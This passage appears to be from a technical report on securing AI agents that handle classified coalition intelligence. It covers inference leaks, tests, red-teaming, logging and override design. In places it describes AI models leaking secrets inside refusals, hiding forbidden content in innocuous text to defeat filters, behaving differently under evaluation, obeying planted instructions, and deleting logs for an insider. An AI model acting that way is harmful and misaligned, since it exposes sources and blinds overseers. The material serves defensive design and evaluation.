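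Other remedies keep a common total but make it less exact. Hiding totals below five would not help here, because six and seven are both above the limit. Rounding to the nearest five would show 5, which would reveal nothing. But if there were eight reports and Berg could read seven, the dashboard would show 10. Only totals from eight to twelve round to 10, so Berg would know that at least one report was missing. Adding a random error to each total avoids that fixed boundary, but the system has to store and reuse the error, or users could average it out over repeated requests.

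*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that adding random errors and checking past queries do not transfer directly to agents, which combine many kinds of result in ordinary language. Both methods can still protect the dashboard, because it is an ordinary database. An agent that reads all seven reports and then writes "several reports mention the bridge" needs the context label.

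### Refusals and missing results

Even the record numbers in the worked example leak information. Berg can open D1 and D2. If a medical planner from nation B can open D4, the two of them can work out that D3 exists. Random identifiers would prevent this and take almost no effort to add.

Even a refusal can confirm that a record exists. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes giving the same reply whether a record is unknown, unavailable or withheld. The paper's test program uses fixed reply templates but has no general check that the replies are indistinguishable. In practice, the replies would also have to take the same amount of time.

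As with a silently narrowed search, the drawback is that Berg may assume a route is safe because the agent gives no warning. The agent could attach the same notice to every search, saying that results may be incomplete and that nation A's duty officer should confirm any route. Because the notice would never change, it would reveal nothing about D3. However, officers may stop reading it, and the duty officer would have to answer many unnecessary calls without revealing the secret.

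A model may also reveal the secret while refusing to disclose it. *Subjects, Not Authors* reports tests in which models had a protected value in their context and received requests designed to obtain it. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 trials, and 27 of those answers were refusals that quoted it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for document search, therefore warns against treating a refusal rate as proof that content stayed protected. If code writes the refusal, the model cannot quote the value in it.

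### A route that reveals its reason

Suppose nation A wants to keep partners' convoys safe without sharing its sources. It moves `plan_route` to a host approved for ORCHID and gives the tool a list of hazards that includes the warning from D3. The tool returns only a route. Combining labels would mark every route ORCHID, so nation A approves releasing routes, without reasons, to all mission members.

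Berg requests a route for the second night, and the tool returns the southern road. Berg has read the road survey and knows that the northern road is shorter and open. Before asking, Berg thought there was a 10% chance that nation A had a warning about the northern bridge. With a warning, the tool always chooses the southern road. Without one, it does so only 5% of the time, for reasons such as traffic. The chance of a warning, given this route, is now

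0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

These probabilities are invented, but they show that the more obvious the northern road would otherwise be, the more information choosing the southern road leaks.

Nation A could hide the reason by also sending south half of the convoys for which there is no warning. The same calculation then gives 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50), or about 18%. But those extra convoys could safely have used the northern road, and the longer southern one uses more fuel and exposes the drivers for longer.

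Two simpler measures make the reason for the route harder to guess, although the route itself still depends on D3. The tool can return one route without scores or rejected alternatives, since a low score for the bridge would point to the warning. It can also accept only the mission's real departure time, because comparing routes for several nights would show which night was dangerous.

### How far filters on meaning can go

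Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter on meaning can be complete, so filtering outgoing text may not catch everything the labels miss. If a model can rewrite its output with any reversible code, and the recipient may know how to decode it, any innocent-looking sentence could encode a forbidden one. A filter that does not know the code would have to block everything or let everything through.

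They support this with Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide from a program's text how it will behave. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite.

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a recipient can combine permitted pieces into forbidden information. A filter that checks one message at a time cannot take account of what the recipient obtained in other sessions. Even if the filter permitted only two answers, a long series of them could convey any text one bit at a time. The recipient must know how to fit the pieces together, though, and they acknowledge that this is not always the case.

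The argument is much weaker when the system restricts who receives what. The proof concerns a filter that has only the text, but the context label applies whatever the wording. An agent that has never received anything from D3 also cannot encode D3 material. The proof matters when nation A releases free text from an ORCHID session to someone without approval. It applies to human reviewers too, since they can't reliably spot a code hidden in ordinary prose.

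Fixed message formats help limit these leaks. Glukhov and colleagues suggest using message templates, few enough for people to check every one. Suppose the coalition's route message allows two roads, eight departure times and two expiry times. That gives 2 × 8 × 2 = 32 possible messages, so each carries at most 5 bits of information, and an officer could check all 32 in an afternoon.

A format also needs a limit on the number of messages. Each message carries 5 bits, enough for one letter of the alphabet, so ten messages could in principle spell a ten-letter name. Checking combinations also soon becomes impractical, because there are 1,024 possible sequences of two messages and 32,768 of three. Allowing one route message per mission keeps the total at 5 bits, but Berg will need a second message if the road floods.

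Filters are still useful against accidental leaks, which involve no secret code, but they miss many. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites research on company confidentiality filters that caught only 74% of what they should have when users' queries did not name the project.

### Rules that depend on history

Aggregation and repeated queries can both leak information because the access rule checks each call separately. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, made access depend on what a person had already read. In their example, a consultant may open any bank's files first, but may not then open a rival bank's. An oil company's files remain available because it does not compete with the banks. Brewer and Nash also restricted writing, since two consultants with rival clients could otherwise exchange information through the files of a client they shared.

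The coalition could adapt this rule by allowing an officer to open any two of the fuel order, the leave list and the closure notice. The system would have to record which documents each officer has opened across all sessions, or a new session would reset the limit. Two officers could still open different pairs and share what they read, so nation A might prefer to keep one history for each partner nation. One officer's search could then lock a whole headquarters out of the third document. Agents make such accidents more likely because they open files their users never asked for.

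Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether models can apply this kind of judgement themselves. In 119 scenarios, several agents each held a harmless table, and an attacking model had a correct plan for combining their answers into something sensitive. Other requests combined answers for a legitimate purpose. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of sensitive combinations the agents prevented, and the second is the share of legitimate ones that succeeded:

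| What the defending agents did | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned step by step | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Also had a list of sensitive combinations | 36% / 76% | 34% / 67% | 76% / 64% |
| Also had the history of queries | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| Also estimated what the questioner knew | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Shared their histories, and any agent could block | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

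The history helped GPT-5 a lot but did not help Qwen, which suggests that a weaker model cannot make good use of it. Sharing histories worked for all three, probably because each agent could then see requests made to the others. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. When the coalition already has a list of combinations, code can check the shared history against it exactly.

Query limits need no list. *Subjects, Not Authors* suggests a budget for how much sensitive data a session may expose, but does not design one. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, work out the mathematics of such a budget. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, then *k* answers leak at most

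*k*ε + an extra term for answers that depend on one another

To keep each answer within ε, the system can return the real answer only some of the time and a blank otherwise. The probability of a real answer is

*t* = min(ε / the most that one answer could leak, 1)

Suppose nation A accepts a total leak of 1 unit over ten requests, and the extra term is zero. Then ε is 0.1. If the worst single answer could leak 0.5 units, *t* is 0.2, so Berg would get a blank reply to four out of five requests. Glukhov and colleagues prove that this method reduces usefulness by the same factor, and that any method that guarantees such a limit also restricts what honest users can learn.

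A planning staff could not work with an agent like that. The worst case for free text would also be very hard to calculate, since it depends on everything Berg might already know. A cap on requests is cruder but more practical, for example one route per mission and a second only if an officer of nation A agrees.

### People who may read the secret

Adams is allowed to read D3, and no check on tool calls can stop Adams from typing the warning into a private phone. Jack Teixeira, a US Air National Guardsman with a top-secret clearance, first retyped classified material for an online chat group and later posted photographs of documents. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

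An agent lets an authorised user leak information faster. An officer who once had to read three hundred reports can ask for a one-page summary, which is easier to remember and to smuggle out. Limiting the number of records per mission reduces what one person can take, but it will sometimes stop an honest planner halfway through a search. The software can also put the reader's name on every page it displays. This may deter people from taking photographs and help investigators trace them, but the name is lost if someone retypes the text.

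People can also misuse an answer with good intentions. Adams might tell Berg in the corridor to take the southern road, without knowing that the agent's advice came from ORCHID. The software should therefore show the context label beside every answer.

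## Testing, logging and approving the system

Before the coalition uses the agent, an assessor has to judge whether the design is good enough. A demonstration in which Adams gets a useful brief and Berg fails to open the source report (D3) proves very little, because it covers two cases out of hundreds.

### A test matrix

A test matrix lists combinations of user, compartment, nation, purpose, mission state and tool, with the answer the checker should give for each. Berg's request for D3 is a poor test on its own, since Berg lacks ORCHID approval and also belongs to the wrong nation. If a programmer accidentally disabled the compartment check, the nation check would still refuse Berg and the test would pass. The assessor should therefore start from a call that the checker ought to allow and change one fact at a time, using test accounts:

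| User and level | Compartment | Nation | Purpose | Mission | Tool call | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, SECRET | ORCHID | A | Resupply planning | Active | `search_reports` for D3 | Allow |
| Test account, CONFIDENTIAL | ORCHID | A | Resupply planning | Active | `search_reports` for D3 | Deny |
| Test account, SECRET | None | A | Resupply planning | Active | `search_reports` for D3 | Deny |
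| Test account, SECRET | ORCHID | B | Resupply planning | Active | `search_reports` for D3 | Deny |
| Test account, SECRET | ORCHID | A | Medical support | Active | `search_reports` for D3 | Deny |
| Adams, SECRET | ORCHID | A | Resupply planning | Expired | `search_reports` for D3 | Deny |
| Adams, SECRET | ORCHID | A | Resupply planning | Active | `plan_route`, after reading D1 | Allow |
| Adams, SECRET | ORCHID | A | Resupply planning | Active | `plan_route`, after reading D1 and D3 | Deny |
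| Adams, SECRET | ORCHID | A | Resupply planning | Active | `send_brief` to Berg, after reading D1 and D2 | Allow |
| Adams, SECRET | ORCHID | A | Resupply planning | Active | `send_brief` to Berg, after reading D1, D2 and D3 | Refer to nation A's release authority |

The CONFIDENTIAL account is needed because Adams and Berg both hold SECRET, so their requests would never reveal a broken level check. The account that declares medical support needs a role that may declare that purpose and a test mission that covers it. Otherwise, the checker would refuse the call for a reason other than the one being tested.

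Software can run every combination. Two levels, ORCHID or no ORCHID, three nations, two purposes, an active or expired mission and four records make 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 192 searches. The access rule allows 41 of them, including one of the 48 searches for D3. The number of tests for outgoing calls is also manageable, because the context label depends on which records the agent has read, not the order in which it read them. Four records make 16 possible contexts to test against each recipient.

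Someone other than the author of the rules should work out the expected answers, and nation A should confirm those for D3. Otherwise the same misunderstanding could appear in both the rules and the tests. The assessor should also repeat some tests with a fact missing or out of date, for example with D3's compartment field deleted or with an ORCHID approval that nation A revoked a minute earlier.

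Sending these calls straight to the enforcement point is better than asking the model to make them, because a model might decline to request D3 for Berg. A fault in the checker would then stay hidden until a different model or a planted instruction triggered the request.

### Wrongful permission and wrongful denial

The checker can allow a call that the rules forbid, or refuse one that they permit. The assessor needs a separate rate for each error:

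- wrongful permission rate = forbidden calls allowed / all forbidden calls
- wrongful denial rate = permitted calls refused / all permitted calls

A single accuracy score does not distinguish wrongly refused searches from wrongly allowed ones. A checker that refused everything would be right in 151 of the 192 searches, or 79%, but it would be unusable because it would also block the 41 searches that should be allowed.

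If Berg wrongly receives D3, nation B may learn who warned nation A about the bridge. The source could then be killed, and nation A might share less in future. If the checker wrongly refuses D3 to Adams, the convoy may cross the northern bridge on the second night. Either error could get people killed, so refusing when in doubt is not automatically the safe policy. Lawrence reported that the Pentagon memo ordering the AI classification pilot likewise described outdated procedures as "endangering" the department's mission.

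The harm from an error depends on the record as well as the type of error. A wrongful refusal of the road survey (D1) might delay Adams by ten minutes, and releasing it by mistake would do little harm. The assessor could therefore tolerate an occasional error on D1 but reject the system after a single wrongful permission on D3.

### What a number of trials can show

Rules in code return the same decision for the same facts, so one run per combination of facts is usually enough. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the assessor has to repeat a test many times to find out, for example, how often a poisoned road survey changes the agent's brief.

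If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% one-sided confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

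Five clean trials, the number in FORGE's classified-file test, are weak evidence of the failure rate on their own. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. An assessor who wants to allow for one failure must plan 473 trials from the start, because adding trials after a failure weakens the calculation. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. If one brief in a hundred contained something it should not, a staff that sent forty briefs would have a 33% chance of at least one leak.

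The trials must also be independent, which is hard to achieve with agents. Richard and colleagues point out that an early variation in an agent's run affects every later step, and that an agent with memory can carry information from one trial into the next. Suppose the assessor runs 30 scenarios ten times each. If all ten runs of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the 300 runs provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. New scenarios therefore add more evidence than repetitions, and each trial should start with a clean memory.

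### Attackers who adapt

Testing with a fixed set of attacks measures how often those attacks work, but a real attacker changes the approach after each failure and keeps whatever succeeds. Suppose one in a hundred ways of wording a planted instruction gets past the agent's defences. Testing random wordings would give a 1% failure rate. An attacker who tried a hundred wordings would have a 63% chance of finding one that works, and could then use it every time.

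The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, warns that security tests for agents can give different results after minor changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Models may also behave differently during evaluation.

Testing components separately can also miss an attack. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which two models each complied with fewer than 3% of attacks, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe output 43% of the time. Separate tests of the planning agent and the terrain sub-agent would therefore not show how the two behave together.

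The assessor needs a red team that has permission to attack the system, knows its rules and can change tactics after each refusal. The team should report how many attempts it made and how many days it spent, as well as the result, because a week of failed attacks does not rule out success by another team or with more time.

Most of the red team's effort should go where a model or a person makes a judgement, such as the wording of the brief to Berg or the release review. Clever wording cannot make the code accept Berg's credential for D3, although an attacker might still change a label or find a route around the checker. If a language model grades the red team's runs, somebody has to test that model first. Richard and colleagues cite work in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but none of its actions, raised a model grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

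### Criteria for agentic command and control

Richard and colleagues have made the fullest public attempt to define what such an assessor should ask for. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They concluded that established methods rely on eight assumptions that agents weaken:

- testers can define the range of behaviour in advance
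- they know what inputs the system will receive
- the set of connected tools and systems stays fixed
- repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process
- evidence stays valid until someone declares a change
- the objective stays fixed
- the behaviour of the parts predicts the behaviour of the whole
- an operator can understand the system and intervene in time

A test report can therefore satisfy every procedure and still not show how the agent will behave in the field. Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims that evidence might support. The right-hand column applies each to the resupply agent:

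| Claim to support | Evidence the assessor could request |
|---|---|
| The agent has a bounded mission | Refusals of calls outside the mission record |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good answer | Reviews of every step, not just the recommended road |
| Software checks high-consequence actions before they run | The test matrix |
| Testers can tell a change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs from the same starting state, now and in a month |
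| They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was warranted | Replays with one saved note removed at a time |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on them in time | The delay between relabelling D1 and updating every chunk and note |
| Evidence about the parts holds for the assembled system | The matrix run again with the terrain sub-agent connected |
| Testers can observe the messages between agents | A log of each message and its label |
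| They can trace an error to its origin | A deliberate error in the sub-agent's output, followed to the brief |
| They can detect new capabilities or goals in the group | Comparisons of tool use by the group and by each agent alone |

These are research proposals, and nobody has validated most of the methods in command and control. Richard and colleagues also leave the last of the eight assumptions, effective human supervision, for later work. This is a serious gap for the coalition, which relies on a reviewer to stop D3 from leaving in a brief. They suggest recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why, since operators who approve nearly everything have in effect handed over the decision. The assessor could also put test briefs containing an invented ORCHID detail in the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

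Approval should also expire. An agent that saves notes can change its behaviour while its version number stays the same, so retesting only after software updates would miss the change. Richard and colleagues describe one remedy: keep a frozen copy of the approved system, replay some live requests through it and compare the results. The coalition could set a fixed expiry date and reopen the approval earlier if it changes the model, adds a tool or admits another nation.

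### What the log must hold

No test covers everything, so investigators need a log from which they can reconstruct each decision. The NGC2 prototype kept no record of what its users did. For Adams's search, the entry might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | When the checker received the call and when it decided |
| User and agents | Adams's attributes at that moment, the planning agent and any sub-agent |
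| Purpose and mission | Resupply planning, and the version of the mission record |
| Tool and arguments | `search_reports`, D3 |
| Labels | D3's label, and the context label before and after the call |
| Rule version | The exact version of the rules that the checker applied |
| Outcome | Allowed, with the result of each condition, and whether the tool ran |
| Approval | The name of anyone who approved the call, and what they saw |

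The assessor can test the log by running an entry through the version of the rules recorded with it, which should produce the same decision. This works only if administrators keep old versions of the rules. If the log records only "allowed", the assessor cannot tell from it whether the checker made a mistake or someone had mislabelled D3.

Explaining why the agent requested D3 takes more data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring prompts, memory and the model's reasoning as well as tool calls, but admit that the resulting logs are large and repetitive. Investigators can replay a run without contacting the live systems if they have recordings of every model output and tool result. Richard and colleagues caution that a replay reproduces only what the software recorded.

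The agent must not be able to alter the logs. In one scenario in the Australian guidance, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The directorate and its partners therefore advise running agents without write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. In the coalition's design, the policy checker and the enforcement point would write the log entries.

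Each log entry needs the combined label of the context, the arguments and the record. The entry for Adams's search is SECRET with ORCHID and releasable only to nation A. Even the entry for Berg's refused search reveals that D3 exists and which approval it requires, so an auditor from nation B should see only that the checker refused a request.

If the coalition kept all log entries in one file, that file would need the strictest label of any entry, and few auditors could open it. Separate logs for each label would let each nation review more of its own officers' activity. Log entries, like the records, should have random identifiers. A log may also need a higher level than any single entry in it, since forty searches about bridges, fuel and drivers can together reveal a convoy.

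### Emergency override

If a mine hits the convoy, Adams needs the medical roster (D4) at once. An emergency override should let Adams declare casualty evacuation as the purpose for a short time. It should not cancel D4's label, which already permits that purpose.

The coalition could set these limits before the mission starts:

- Only officers named in the mission record may use the override, and they start it on a separate screen. The agent has no tool for it, because a planted instruction could call that tool.
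- It opens one record for one officer for one hour. An extension needs the duty officer's approval.
- It can change the purpose, the area or the mission's expiry, but not the level, compartments or releasability, which belong to the originator.
- The software opens D4 in a fresh session, so that its label does not block further use of the planning session.
- The duty officer receives an alert at once. Within a day, a security officer and the roster's owner compare the log with what happened.

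The reviewers should also count overrides. If officers need one every week, the mission records probably leave out a routine task. If nobody has used an override for a year, it is sensible to run a drill and test that access ends after the hour.

The override cannot give D3 to Berg, even if Berg's trucks are approaching the northern bridge. Nation A needs a release officer on call for such cases, preferably with a pre-drafted warning that reveals as little as possible about the source.

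According to Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, the US Army's requirements for Project Griffin, a pilot of agents that defend its networks, include a complete audit trail, a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, and an "undo" function for commands the agents have issued. Undoing a command can restore a blocked network connection, but it can't reverse the disclosure of a roster that Adams has already read, so limits on access have to apply beforehand.

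### The Five Eyes guidance and the Pentagon's plans

The Australian guidance also bears on whether the coalition should use this agent at all. Australia's co-authors were the cyber security agencies of Britain, Canada and New Zealand and two American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency. The five countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May. It sorts the risks into five categories:

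- privilege: an agent has more access than its task requires, or an attacker takes over its identity
- design and configuration: for example, software checks permissions once at startup and keeps relying on the old answer
- behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, deceives people or follows an attacker's instructions
- structure: a fault spreads through connected agents and tools
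- accountability: nobody can work out which agent or decision caused a result

The agencies advise giving an agent only the access its task needs, and never broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. They want a central policy checker to verify identity and authorisation for each request, and they want important actions to use short-lived credentials. They also say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that any delegation needs an expiry time and a record of who granted it. The coalition's design follows most of this advice.

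The system does not follow the agencies' advice that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Reading SECRET reports to route a convoy is sensitive and not low-risk. The agencies were aware of military users, since their introduction says that agents increasingly operate in the defence sector. They set the limit because gaps in current evaluations make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Until methods and standards mature, they want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

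The Pentagon, which includes the National Security Agency, is moving in the opposite direction. Its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Davidovic, calls for agents in battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In the strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. He argued that military AI will be a race won by speed.

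Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, made the practical case to Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), two weeks after the Five Eyes guidance appeared. He recalled analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. He credited the Maven system and a data platform with cutting targeting times "from days into seconds" in the war with Iran and helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets. He also reported over 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil, well below the department's other counts.

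Delay does have a downside, as the convoy example shows. But Stanley's figures measure speed and volume, mostly for systems that may not be agents. His statement gives no error rates, so it doesn't address the agencies' concern that nobody can yet show how often an agent will do something it should not.

The two positions conflict most directly over approval. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth now treats barriers in testing and in authority to operate (the formal permission to run a system) as "operational risks". His team for removing these barriers can waive any requirement not in a statute. The Department of War nevertheless promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it launched Agent Network in June.

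Time pressure is a weak reason to waive the access tests, since software could run all 192 searches in minutes. Red-teaming and the trials of human reviewers take longer, but an assessor could restrict the agent's access while they continue. The agencies recommend starting with little access and autonomy, adding more as results justify it and withdrawing it after failures. The coalition might begin with an agent that searches unclassified road reports and cannot send messages. Access to D1 would go beyond the agencies' limit, and access to D3 would go much further. An assessor who approves either should record which evidence justified it, who accepted the remaining risk, and when the approval ends.
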